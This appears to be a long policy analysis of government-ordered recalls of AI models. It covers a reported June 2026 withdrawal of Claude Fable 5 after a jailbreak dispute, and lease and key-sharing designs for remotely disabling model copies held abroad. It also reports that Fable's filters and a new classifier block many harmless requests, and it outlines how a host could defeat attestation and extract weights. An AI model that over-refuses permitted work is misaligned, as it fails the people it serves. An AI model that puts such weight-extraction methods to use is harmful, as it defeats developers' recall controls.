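### Promises to keep a service running

American cloud companies have tried to reassure Europeans by promising to resist government orders, including those from their own government. In April 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would contest any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, in court if necessary. Microsoft promised to write this commitment into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. It also said it would store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and arrange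 for European partners to keep services running if it lost in court. Amazon's cloud business has made a similar pledge, and it designed its European Sovereign Cloud to keep working if it loses its connection to the rest of the world.

A cloud company that has promised to contest an order will probably still have to comply while the case goes on, unless a court suspends the order. A customer could be without service for months even if the company eventually wins. The pledges also cover only the cloud company's own operations. If the US government sends its letter to Anthropic, Claude could become unavailable on Amazon's servers in Germany even though the servers keep running.

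These pledges don't seem to stop a provider from withdrawing a model because it has found a dangerous fault, since they apply only to government orders. Ordinary service contracts are more likely to be an obstacle. It is harder if a government orders a suspension for a sound safety reason and the provider privately agrees. Microsoft would then have promised its European customers to fight an order that it thinks is right. A short exception for serious safety faults would solve this if an independent body could check the reason. Without that check, a government could label any political cutoff a safety measure.

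Microsoft's backup arrangements could matter more than its promise to sue. If the backups contained a closed model's weights as well as the cloud's software, a European partner could keep running that model after its developer withdrew it. But Microsoft's commitment refers to code, and a developer such as OpenAI would have good reason to keep its weights out of the backups.

### The American government as a customer

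The United States has sought the kind of assurance for itself that other countries want from it. In February 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and excluded the company from government contracts. Grogan describes this as a refusal to leave national security AI up to private companies with their own usage policies. On 6 March the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, circulated a draft contract clause with a similar aim.

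GSA's draft clause would have required contractors to grant an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use their AI systems for any lawful government purpose for the duration of the contract (quoted in Venable, 2026). The systems could not have refused a task on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies, according to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). The clause would also have overridden conflicting commercial terms, as Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* explains.

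The "irrevocable" licence would have lasted only as long as the contract, and it would have granted a right to use the system without possession of its weights. A vendor could still have switched off a faulty model on its own servers. But it might have been in breach of contract if it had no replacement ready, and it could not have cited its own terms of service as an excuse. The ban on refusals based on company policy would also have made it harder to tighten a filter after discovering a new kind of misuse, unless a law required the change.

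Contractors objected, and the GSA published a revised clause on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new version retreats from the sweeping licence and replaces a ban on all foreign AI components with a preference for language models that American companies develop and operate. The revision was still a proposal, open to comment.

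Other governments could copy the March wording, but they would get less from it. An American agency that relies on an irrevocable licence is dealing with a company under its own government's jurisdiction. If India put the same words into a contract with Anthropic and the US government then ordered a cutoff, Anthropic would obey the order. India might have a claim for damages, but Anthropic would argue that the law had made performance impossible, and Claude would stay off in the meantime.

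## The worldwide withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic turned off its two newest models in every country within hours, because the US government had ordered it to stop serving foreigners. The main model came back 19 days later with stronger safeguards. The episode is the best real test so far of how quickly a developer can recall a model it hosts itself. It also settled an argument about who decides on a recall, though not in the way Anthropic wanted.

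### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both were built on the same underlying model, but Mythos had fewer safeguards. Fable was for the general public, and it passed certain requests, including those about cybersecurity and biology, to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. About 200 firms had some form of access to Mythos through the programme in early June, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

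At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. With immediate effect, the company needed a licence to supply either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it could not obey the order while still serving Americans. Its other models stayed available.

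On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos. The partners were American organisations that run or protect critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and Fable returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July.

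Published accounts disagree on some dates and durations. Mayer Brown places the second letter one week after the first, but the dates it gives are two weeks apart. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* dates Mythos's return to 30 June, but Anthropic received approval on 26 June and had already restored some access by the 30th. Bove's (2026) *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* rounds the length down to two weeks, but the order was in force for 18 days and the public was without Fable for 19.

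It is less clear whether the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost any access. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists it among the bodies that Anthropic cut off, but also describes its access as still under discussion a few days earlier. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the agency was "set to" get Mythos, and Hürriyet Daily News described the EU as still in talks when the order came. Most likely, Anthropic had agreed to give ENISA access, but the agency had not yet started using the model.

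### A grave bypass or a narrow one

Both sides agree that the order followed a report of a jailbreak, meaning a way to get a model to do something its safeguards should block. Researchers at Amazon had found the jailbreak. The two sides disagree about how serious it was.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, publicly made the government's case. As Rozenshtein relays it, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks described the export order as a reluctant last resort against a company that he said put its consumer product ahead of safety. He also said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable.

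Anthropic called the bypass narrow. It said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, known software flaws. It later tested other models on the same material and reported that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In the 30 June post it also disclosed that Fable had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had not mentioned this in its first statement. Every model it tested could also write such code, including its small Haiku 4.5.

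Anthropic has the stronger case on the technical question. Its claim about other models is specific enough for outsiders to check, while the government has published no comparable evidence. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's AI testers examined Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong, which is hard to reconcile with talk of a cyber weapon. But this is Anthropic's account of the testers' view. Amazon, as a large investor in Anthropic, also had little reason to exaggerate a problem with Fable.

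The government was also deciding about a model that had been public for three days. It couldn't be sure that a narrow bypass would stay the only one, and Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. A precaution can be reasonable even if the danger later proves small, but a worldwide order with no published criteria is harder to defend.

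Other motives may have played a part. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Foreign ministries could not have told whether the withdrawal was a safety recall or the result of a political quarrel.

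### How well the recall worked

The recall was fast and complete. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, and by the end of the evening none of them could use it. The recall required no cooperation from any foreign government or customer.

The withdrawal was also crude. The order only required Anthropic to block particular users, but Anthropic didn't know which of its users were American, so it had to take the model away from everyone. A developer that checked nationality at sign-up could have cut off only foreigners. That would have been much worse for them, because American customers would have had less reason to complain. Nvidia and Adobe were among the American firms that lobbied for Fable's return, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*.

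Customers who rented the models through large cloud companies lost them at the same time. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the duty to comply fell on the model's supplier, so the customer's choice of platform made no difference. These customers may also have waited longer to get Fable back. On 30 June Anthropic gave a date for restoring it on its own services, but promised only to restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as quickly as possible.

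Anthropic fixed the problem by changing the safeguards and reported no change to the weights. With the government's help, it trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic had already deliberately set Fable's filters to refuse many requests that were probably innocent, and the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

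Nineteen days is a poor measure of how long a repair takes, because part of the delay was negotiation and Anthropic does not give the date on which the classifier was ready. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, who said they would lift the restrictions once the government's security concerns had been dealt with. OpenAI did not need the government's agreement to change GPT-4o's instructions, and did so within hours of recognising that the model had become sycophantic.

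The recall was easier than most would be because few organisations can come to depend on a model in three days, and most could go back to Opus 4.8. But Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses with Fable or Mythos already in their production systems stopped in the middle of tasks. The loss mattered more to people who used Mythos to find security holes before attackers did. According to the German Marshall Fund, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The same order a year after release would have taken effect just as fast and done far more damage.

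### Whose decision it was

Anthropic complied with the order but said it was wrong. The company objected to "recalling a commercial model" over one narrow bypass, and argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop all new releases by frontier developers. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that governments should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous. He had also asked for protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions, but the June order included no such protection.

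A developer that can stop its model everywhere can also be forced to do so. In June the company judged that the model should stay up, but it was overruled. This complicates the case for developer custody, whose supporters usually imagine the company finding a fault and acting on its own judgement. The Council on Foreign Relations concluded that the government, not the companies, will determine when a model is too dangerous.

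The order also influenced OpenAI, which hadn't received it. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported that this early release was limited to the US. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step.

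Anthropic meanwhile promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official testing. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score close to zero on the first criterion, since other models could do the same. A scale like this would give a government a standard to cite when it orders a recall and help foreign customers judge whether the order was made in good faith, but it remains voluntary, and the companies writing it have models to sell.

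### Who would have kept Fable

Suppose a French ministry had been running Fable on the morning of 12 June under an arrangement with Anthropic like those American cloud companies already sell. Its access the next day would have depended on who could run the weights without Anthropic's help.

| Arrangement | Night of 12 June | After 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access, including through a rented cloud | Model stops | New version with the stricter filter |
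| Connected site that must check in with the developer | Model stops soon after Anthropic refuses the checks | New version |
| Partner-run cloud that forwards requests or holds sealed weights | Model stops | New version |
| Partner-run cloud whose staff can load the weights | Model runs until the partner decides otherwise | Old or new version, as the partner prefers |
| Disconnected copy | Model runs | Old version until staff install the new filter |

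A connected site would have made little difference. If Fable had come with the same half-hour limit as Google's connected Gemini, the ministry would probably have lost access to it before the next morning.

It is unclear what would have happened on a partner-run cloud. The letter bound Anthropic, not a French operator such as S3NS. But American export rules can still apply to an item abroad, and S3NS depends on an American supplier for updates. The French government would have pressed S3NS to keep the model running. My best guess is that S3NS's lawyers would have argued for several days while Fable stayed available.

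A disconnected copy would have kept working, and nobody in Washington or San Francisco could have stopped it that night. The order was meant to contain a faulty safeguard, but the ministry would have been left with that safeguard while the order was in force, because Anthropic would probably have needed a licence to send the new classifier to Paris. After 1 July the ministry could have installed the new classifier, but its programmers might not have wanted one that interrupts harmless work more often.

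Fable and Mythos share an underlying model. If ministry staff had been able to read Fable's weights and switch off the outside filters, they would also have had something close to Mythos, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations.

A ministry running the old filter for a few hundred vetted officials would have added little danger unless the weights leaked, because the fault weakened a barrier against hostile users and such staff are mostly not hostile. A partner-run cloud serving thousands of companies would have been more exposed, because anyone with an account could have tried the bypass. Anthropic also requires Fable data to be kept for 30 days so that it can spot such attempts, but it would have received no records from a disconnected site.

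Few of the people who lost Fable would have benefited from a state-held copy. Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, complained the day after the shutdown that hospitals, companies and researchers had lost access. Those users would have kept access only if the British government had run Fable as a national service, which takes far more hardware than running a copy for one ministry.

A disconnected site would probably not have had Fable on 12 June. Someone would have had to carry in the files and test them within three days of release, and customers in the UAE have waited months for some OpenAI models. The ministry would have been running an older Claude model, which the order did not cover. A local copy therefore protects its holder much better when an established model is withdrawn than when a new one is.

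### What politicians asked for

The reactions came quickly, and newspapers tended to file them all under sovereignty. They contain three separate requests, with quite different consequences for recall.

Many leaders wanted guaranteed access to American models. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, hosted the G7 summit at Evian that week. On 17 June he said it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He strongly urged the United States not to keep such models to itself. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, told the summit that Europeans should be able to use the best models safely. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman on technological sovereignty, challenged anyone to name a more trusted partner than Europe.

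The US administration seemed willing to discuss that idea. Newsquawk's *The US and Europe have discussed creating a "trusted partner" scheme*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Lutnick had raised such a scheme with European diplomats at the summit. Henna Virkkunen, a Commission vice-president, took up the ban with the administration in Washington the following week. Britain asked for its own exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web. Chandler (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies* that the administration had not committed to a scheme by 22 June. The letter of 26 June did include trusted partners, but they were American.

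Guaranteed access is the safest of the requests because the developer could still recall a model. It is also the hardest to make reliable, because an exception for safety faults would have allowed the June order.

Other politicians wanted home-grown models. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), published on 15 June, called for more European computing power, efforts to attract engineers from abroad, and French and European frontier research. Carns wanted Britain to build its own cutting-edge models, and Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, complained that Britain had put safety ahead of building capable AI. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, stressed AI's military importance, but in the remarks Nolan quotes he did not say how Britain should acquire it. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not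 to "build out and diversify". Macron promised more money for French AI in case international cooperation failed, and spoke of a joint effort with India.

The developer of a French frontier model could still recall it, and its home government could still order a recall, but for France that government would be its own. Germany or Spain would depend on decisions in Paris, which they may find more comfortable than decisions in Washington.

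Hardly anyone asked to possess model weights. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, came closest when he said that Europe needed its own language models and open-weight models. The French council defended open-source AI, partly because outsiders can audit it. Woodward and Rogoyski later gave the most explicit advice, which was mainly about open-weight models. They said states should keep the weights they have lawfully obtained, along with enough machines to run them, and should not assume that they can always download a model again. None of these people publicly asked Anthropic for a copy of Fable, though a defence ministry that wanted one would be unlikely to have told a reporter.

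### What governments paid for afterwards

The largest European announcements of the summer came before the order, so they could not have been a response to it. The EU announced its sovereignty package on 3 June. Britain set up its £500 million Sovereign AI Unit in April and announced a £1.1 billion hardware plan in early June.

In July the European Commission adopted an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. According to the German Marshall Fund, the plan aims to improve model testing and create structured arrangements for secure access to advanced models. The second aim continues the request for guaranteed access, but the Commission cannot grant access to a model that an American company holds.

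The clearest financial commitment came on 2 December, when seven European countries launched EFAI, a non-profit research laboratory, in Paris. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes it as a public-private initiative for sovereign European AI research. Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, and governments will contribute computing time, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion, which presumably includes the public contribution. It expects work to begin in the second quarter of 2027.

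Plans for the laboratory also appear to predate the June order. *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that France, Germany and the Commission announced what appears to be the same project in November 2025 and planned to launch it in late March. The withdrawal may have helped to raise money for it, but the launch still came eight months late. EFAI's initial funding is also small for a frontier laboratory. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections that training a single frontier model in late 2027 will cost $1 billion to $3 billion, so the funding might cover one model at the low end of that range.

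Some governments changed suppliers. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it would replace the American data-analysis company Palantir with a French firm, ChapsVision. Tom's Hardware reports that France cited the Anthropic episode. Germany's domestic intelligence agency made a similar change. But software for sorting intelligence files is much easier to replace than a frontier model.

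Elsewhere, governments and companies kept using American AI. Amazon began hosting two OpenAI models in India in August, and Abu Dhabi signed further agreements with OpenAI in November. Britain spends about 90% of its cloud budget with the large American providers, according to Mark Boost, who runs a competing British company. In October, Britain sought powers to inspect and regulate foreign AI companies. None of these measures would keep a closed American model running if there were another order like the one in June.

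## Technical means of disabling a copy held abroad

A disconnected copy of Fable would have kept working through the June 2026 order, but Anthropic could not have withdrawn it even with a good reason. Developers would prefer a copy that runs abroad but that they can shut off. Such a copy is difficult to build, as Microsoft found in 2024 when it was considering sending model weights to the UAE.

Shortly after Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, which now leads Stargate UAE, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in an interview that a second phase of the deal could include exporting model weights (Free Malaysia Today, *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*). He gave no firm date, and the US Commerce Department would have had to approve. Microsoft executives said the technology might later go to other countries, such as Turkey and Egypt.

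Smith said nobody could yet encrypt weights while a model was using them, and that promising methods were at least a year off. One alternative was a "vault within a vault", a separate, restricted-access part of the data centre for the chips and weights. If G42 broke the agreement, Microsoft could also impose financial penalties through arbitration in London and seize assets in many countries.

Neither the vault nor the penalties would have let Microsoft turn off a copy of the model. The vault would have kept out thieves and curious employees, but it would still have been in the UAE, where the government could order the guards to open it. Penalties might deter a company, but they would matter less to a government that believed it needed the model.

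### Encrypting weights in use

Weights are easy to encrypt on a disk but hard to protect while the model runs, because the chip has to multiply the user's input by the unencrypted weights. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that this computation needs full access to them.

Some researchers avoid this by computing directly on encrypted numbers, but the method is still very slow. *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026) announced a system from the company Belfort that runs an 8-billion-parameter model at two tokens (word fragments) a second. Kimi K3 has 350 times as many parameters. Bel-0 hides the user's prompts from whoever runs the model, whereas a developer with a copy abroad needs to hide the weights.

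Chipmakers instead used confidential computing, which also protects connected Gemini and makes the weights readable only inside a sealed area of the hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this protects the weights in the main processor, in the AI chips' memory and on the links between them. Nvidia says in *Confidential AI Solutions* that it supports this on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips. The first of Google's own AI chips to offer it followed in November 2026, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. Smith's missing technique is now standard on the hardware that runs frontier models.

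### How a developer releases and withholds a key

Nvidia publishes a design for developers that want to run closed models on a customer's premises. It works roughly as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, sends the encrypted file to the customer, and writes a policy that lists the software and hardware settings it will accept.
2. The customer starts the machine in its protected mode. The hardware takes a measurement of the software it has loaded, a kind of fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
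3. For attestation, the chips sign a report containing that measurement. The signature depends on a private key that the manufacturer fused into the chip.
4. A key-release service checks the signatures and compares the measurement with the developer's policy.
5. If everything matches, the service sends the decryption key in a form that only the sealed area can open.
6. The software decrypts the weights inside the sealed area and starts answering requests.

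If the service does not release the key at the fifth step, the customer has an encrypted file it cannot use. Whoever runs the service therefore decides whether the model starts. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* treats the key-release authority as a separate party from the developer and the customer, and warns that the design gives no protection if someone compromises the authority's administrator.

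Refusing a key does not stop a copy that is already running. As Nvidia notes, the attestation check typically happens once, at startup. After that the machine has the key, so a host that wants to keep a recalled model will avoid restarting the machine.

In April 2026 the American cloud company Cirrascale announced a server that runs Google's Gemini on customers' own premises. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, said the model exists only in memory that empties when the power goes off. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) reports that tampering also shuts the machine down and leaves a marker, after which it has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. Customers who never allow an outside connection get a new version by exchanging the whole server, and the old one is purged. This is close to a physical recall, but it depends on the customer handing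 over the machine. Driggers did not explain how a disconnected server gets its model back after a power cut. If it needs Google's help, Google can end the model's use at the next power failure by refusing, though a ministry with good backup generators could put that off for a long time.

A lease closes this gap by adding an expiry time. Before the deadline, the software in the sealed area must receive a renewal, which is a short signed message from the developer. If none arrives, the software erases the key and the weights from memory and stops. The developer can therefore recall the model by no longer sending renewals. The software needs a clock that the host cannot set back.

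Connected Gemini already works much like a very short lease, because it has a half-hour limit on missed checks. A disconnected site could use a longer lease if someone brought in the renewals by hand. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests delivering licences for AI chips on physical media, and the same method would work for a model.

### Products, trials and proposals

Locked copies of closed models, including Gemini, are already on the market. ElevenLabs also offers its AI voice models to governments, hospitals and financial firms to run on their own servers, according to Fortanix, which supplies the key management. The vendors mostly present the technology as a way to protect trade secrets. They do not advertise leases long enough to keep a ministry's copy running through a political dispute.

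OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released a standard in September 2026 that comes closer to a recall tool. Its Weight Custody Manifest lets a developer set the conditions for decrypting weights and withdraw access later if those conditions change. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it is still a preview for developers. The public demonstration uses made-up evidence and a placeholder key, and its 91 tests check the logic, not the hardware. OPAQUE says it has separately run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers.

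Google DeepMind has tried the same kind of protection for a different purpose. *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a trial that kept secret both the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model, and a set of test questions.

Licences for chips are still proposals. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes temporary passwords that each unlock a fixed amount of computation. When that runs out, the chip shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another password. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimates that existing chips with fairly common security features could support this within a year through an update to their built-in software.

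Chip licences would be a crude way to recall one model, because they would stop everything on the chip, including other developers' open-weight models. They also expire after a set amount of use, so a licence that lasts a busy ministry a week could last a less busy one for months. Few governments that want independence would buy machines that need licences from a foreign authority.

Another possibility is to leave part of the model with the developer. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming “Open AI”*, argue for models that anyone can run locally while the owner keeps control. The simplest way to split a model would be to keep its last few layers of calculation on the developer's servers. But a language model produces one token at a time, so every token would need a trip to the developer and back. If the trip takes 0.2 seconds, a single conversation can go no faster than this:

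1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 tokens per second

If the developer kept part of the model outside the host country, it could stop the copy at once, but a broken cable would stop it too. A host with good engineers might also train a substitute for the missing part. This would be harder if the developer kept more of the model, but the arrangement would then look more like ordinary hosted access.

### Checking where a machine is

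Attestation shows what software a machine is running but not where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one without the user noticing. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

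*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organisation managing a machine should sign a certificate for the unique number in the machine's processor. Anyone checking the machine can then confirm who manages it, which adds a few milliseconds. This would reassure a bank that rents servers from Amazon, but it does much less for a developer whose model runs in a defence ministry, because the ministry would be signing the certificates for its own machines.

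A developer could check a machine's location by measuring how quickly it replies. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the machine is at most 1,000 kilometres away. This check could reveal that somebody had shipped a server from Abu Dhabi to Beijing. But a ministry could ignore a recall without moving its server, and the check would not detect that.

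### When the host is the attacker

The host of a sovereign copy owns the building and employs the guards and engineers. It can keep the machines for years, open them whenever it likes, and ask its intelligence services for help. Commercial confidential computing is designed to resist much weaker opponents, such as a dishonest administrator or a hacker who has broken into the cloud company's software.

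The manufacturers openly state that their protections do not cover physical attacks. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes them, as well as side channels, which are indirect leaks of information from a working machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's technology, says the security model trusts whoever physically hosts the hardware not to attack it. Intel (2025) repeated that physical attacks of the kind researchers had just published were out of scope for its products.

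Those researchers, from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology, showed in October 2025 that someone with physical access could extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected areas. SecurityWeek reports that the stolen keys could also undermine Nvidia's protection for AI chips. In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues disclosed in *DDRop* that a small, low-cost device can interfere with protected Intel and AMD machines. On Intel machines, the device can forge the evidence that a machine is trustworthy.

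Forged evidence is especially damaging to a lease because the key-release service would send the key to a machine with no real protection, and the host could then read and save the weights. After that, the host could keep using them even if the developer stopped sending renewals. Pogorelec notes that no one can tell from a valid signature whether an attacker has already stolen the signing key.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* says that physical attacks on chip licences might require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That difficulty would help stop somebody from training a large model, but it gives less protection against a host that wants to keep a finished one. The host needs to succeed only once and can then run the stolen weights on unprotected machines.

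Better hardware may not be available soon. Sakurai says a fix for the 2025 attacks requires changes inside the processor and is not realistic as of 2026. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* reports that AMD announced tamper-resistant chips in November, but these belong to a range for devices such as sensors and vehicles, not for data centres that serve frontier models.

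The published attacks were carried out in laboratories, and stealing a frontier model from a working server could be harder. But the researchers were academics with limited budgets, and a state's intelligence agency would presumably do at least as well. A developer should therefore assume that a capable government could extract the weights if it decided to.

The locks still help deter governments that have not already decided to break them. A government can keep an unlocked model after a recall by doing nothing, but to keep a locked one it has to plan a theft, probably before it knows that a recall is coming, and risk losing access to future models if the developer finds out. Singapore would have a lot to lose by breaking into a Gemini server. A government that expected war, or expected to lose access anyway, might be more willing to take the risk.

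### How long should a lease last?

If the hardware resists tampering and a ministry renews its lease often enough to always have nearly the full period left, the model will keep running for about that long after the developer stops granting renewals. The length of the lease is therefore both the longest delay before a recall takes effect and the longest outage the ministry can withstand without losing the model.

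Days without the model = length of the withdrawal − days left on the lease

If the answer is negative, the ministry loses no days. The table applies Fable's 19-day absence to three leases. Its last column is for a ministry that renews only when its lease runs out, so the cutoff comes, on average, halfway through the lease.

| Lease | Longest a faulty model keeps running | Days lost in a 19-day withdrawal, just after renewal | Average days lost if the ministry renews only at expiry |
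|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 18 | 18.5 |
| 7 days | 7 days | 12 | 15.5 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 0 | 6 |

A 30-day lease would have kept a ministry's copy running throughout the withdrawal, provided that the lease had been renewed regularly. It would also let a model that helps people attack hospitals run for up to 30 days after the developer found the fault. A one-day lease limits that danger to a day but gives almost no protection against a political cutoff. Changing the lease length cannot favour justified recalls over unjustified ones, because the software can detect only that a renewal did not arrive.

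The right lease length depends partly on what is wrong with the model. Letting a model that flatters users run for another month may be tolerable, but even a day may be too long if the model helps with a biological weapon. The developer has to choose the length before it knows what will go wrong.

The developer could start a new model on a one-day lease and lengthen the lease as it gains experience with the model. Faults are more likely to be unknown in a model's first weeks, when the ministry also depends on it least. The developer could also keep the previous model available on a 30-day lease. In June, a ministry with that arrangement would have lost Fable after a day but could have kept using Opus 4.8. If a later order covered every model, the ministry would still have a month to negotiate or find a replacement. This seems better than using one lease length for every model, though it requires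 enough machines to run two models.

### Who else could hold a key

Governments worry about leases mainly because the developer can refuse renewal on its own, and its home state can order it to refuse. Sharing control over renewal is an obvious response, but who gains depends on how that control is shared.

The simplest arrangement requires both the developer and the host to approve each renewal. This gives the host no new power, because it could already switch off its own machines. The developer can still stop the model by withholding approval, and the US government can order the developer to do so. If instead the model stops only when both agree, the host can veto any recall, which leaves it in much the same position as if it had an ordinary local copy.

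Adding a third party gives a real compromise. Cryptographers can divide a secret into three shares so that any two recover it. As a toy example, let the secret be 7 and draw the line y = 7 + 3x. The three shares are the heights of the line at x = 1, 2 and 3:

10, 13 and 16

Anyone with two of these can draw the line and follow it back to 7. One share alone does not fix a line. (Real schemes use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share gives away nothing.)

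The developer, the host and a third party, such as a Swiss institute, could each hold a share of the key that signs renewals, with any two shares enough to sign. If the developer wanted to stop the model and the host wanted to keep it running, the institute would decide. The shares should not form the key that decrypts the weights, because the host and the institute could then combine theirs once and leave the developer with no further say. If the institute depended on American funding or software, the developer's home state might influence two of the three parties.

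In an escrow arrangement, a third party stores the weights and releases them to the host under conditions that everyone has agreed in advance, such as the developer's bankruptcy or a cutoff unrelated to safety. Until then, the developer can recall the model normally. After the release, only the host can recall it, so a mistaken release by the escrow holder is permanent. The holder would also have to decide quickly, because a decision that took a month would not have helped the host in June. The home state could also forbid the transfer if it had power over the holder.

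A third option is a lease that the developer must renew unless it cites one of a few named safety grounds. The promise to renew is weak if the developer judges the grounds itself, since any sensible list would include a jailbreak like the one behind the June order. An outside assessor could check the developer's claim, but a slow or sceptical assessor might leave a dangerous model running.

The developer could be allowed to act first and explain afterwards. Suppose a model has a one-day lease, the developer may stop renewals for three days on its own, and the assessor then decides whether they resume. A faulty model would run for at most a day after renewals stop. An unjustified cutoff would leave the host without the model for two or three days, compared with 18 or 19 days under a plain one-day lease. The assessor would need its own means of issuing renewals, because a US government order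 could prevent the developer from resuming them.

The table compares these arrangements assuming that the host has not broken the hardware's security. A host that has broken it can block a recall on its own under any of them.

| Arrangement | Who could block a justified recall | Who could force an unjustified one |
|---|---|---|
| Plain lease | Nobody | The developer, or its home state through it |
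| Renewal needs both developer and host | Nobody | The developer, or its home state through it |
| Stopping needs both developer and host | The host | Nobody without the host's consent |
| Any two of developer, host and institute can renew | The host and the institute together | The developer and the institute together |
| Weights in escrow | The escrow holder, by releasing them; afterwards the host alone | The developer or its home state, until a release |
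| Safety-only lease, developer judges | Nobody | The developer, or a home state that presses it to cite safety |
| Safety-only lease, assessor rules after three days | The assessor, after the first three days | The developer or its home state for three days; longer only with the assessor's agreement |

The last arrangement looks the most promising, but three days is a short time to settle a technical dispute. An assessor with only the verbal evidence that Anthropic described in June would have had to guess. The contract would need to state what happens if the assessor is still unsure after three days. If the model stays off, a government can prolong a political cutoff by keeping its evidence vague, but if the model is turned back on, the host can use it even when the developer has found a danger it cannot yet prove.

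## Does local control make mistakes harder to undo? The argument and the objections

Leases, shared keys and outside assessors all try to protect a government from a cutoff without leaving a dangerous model running. A developer that would rather hand over nothing can rely on this argument:

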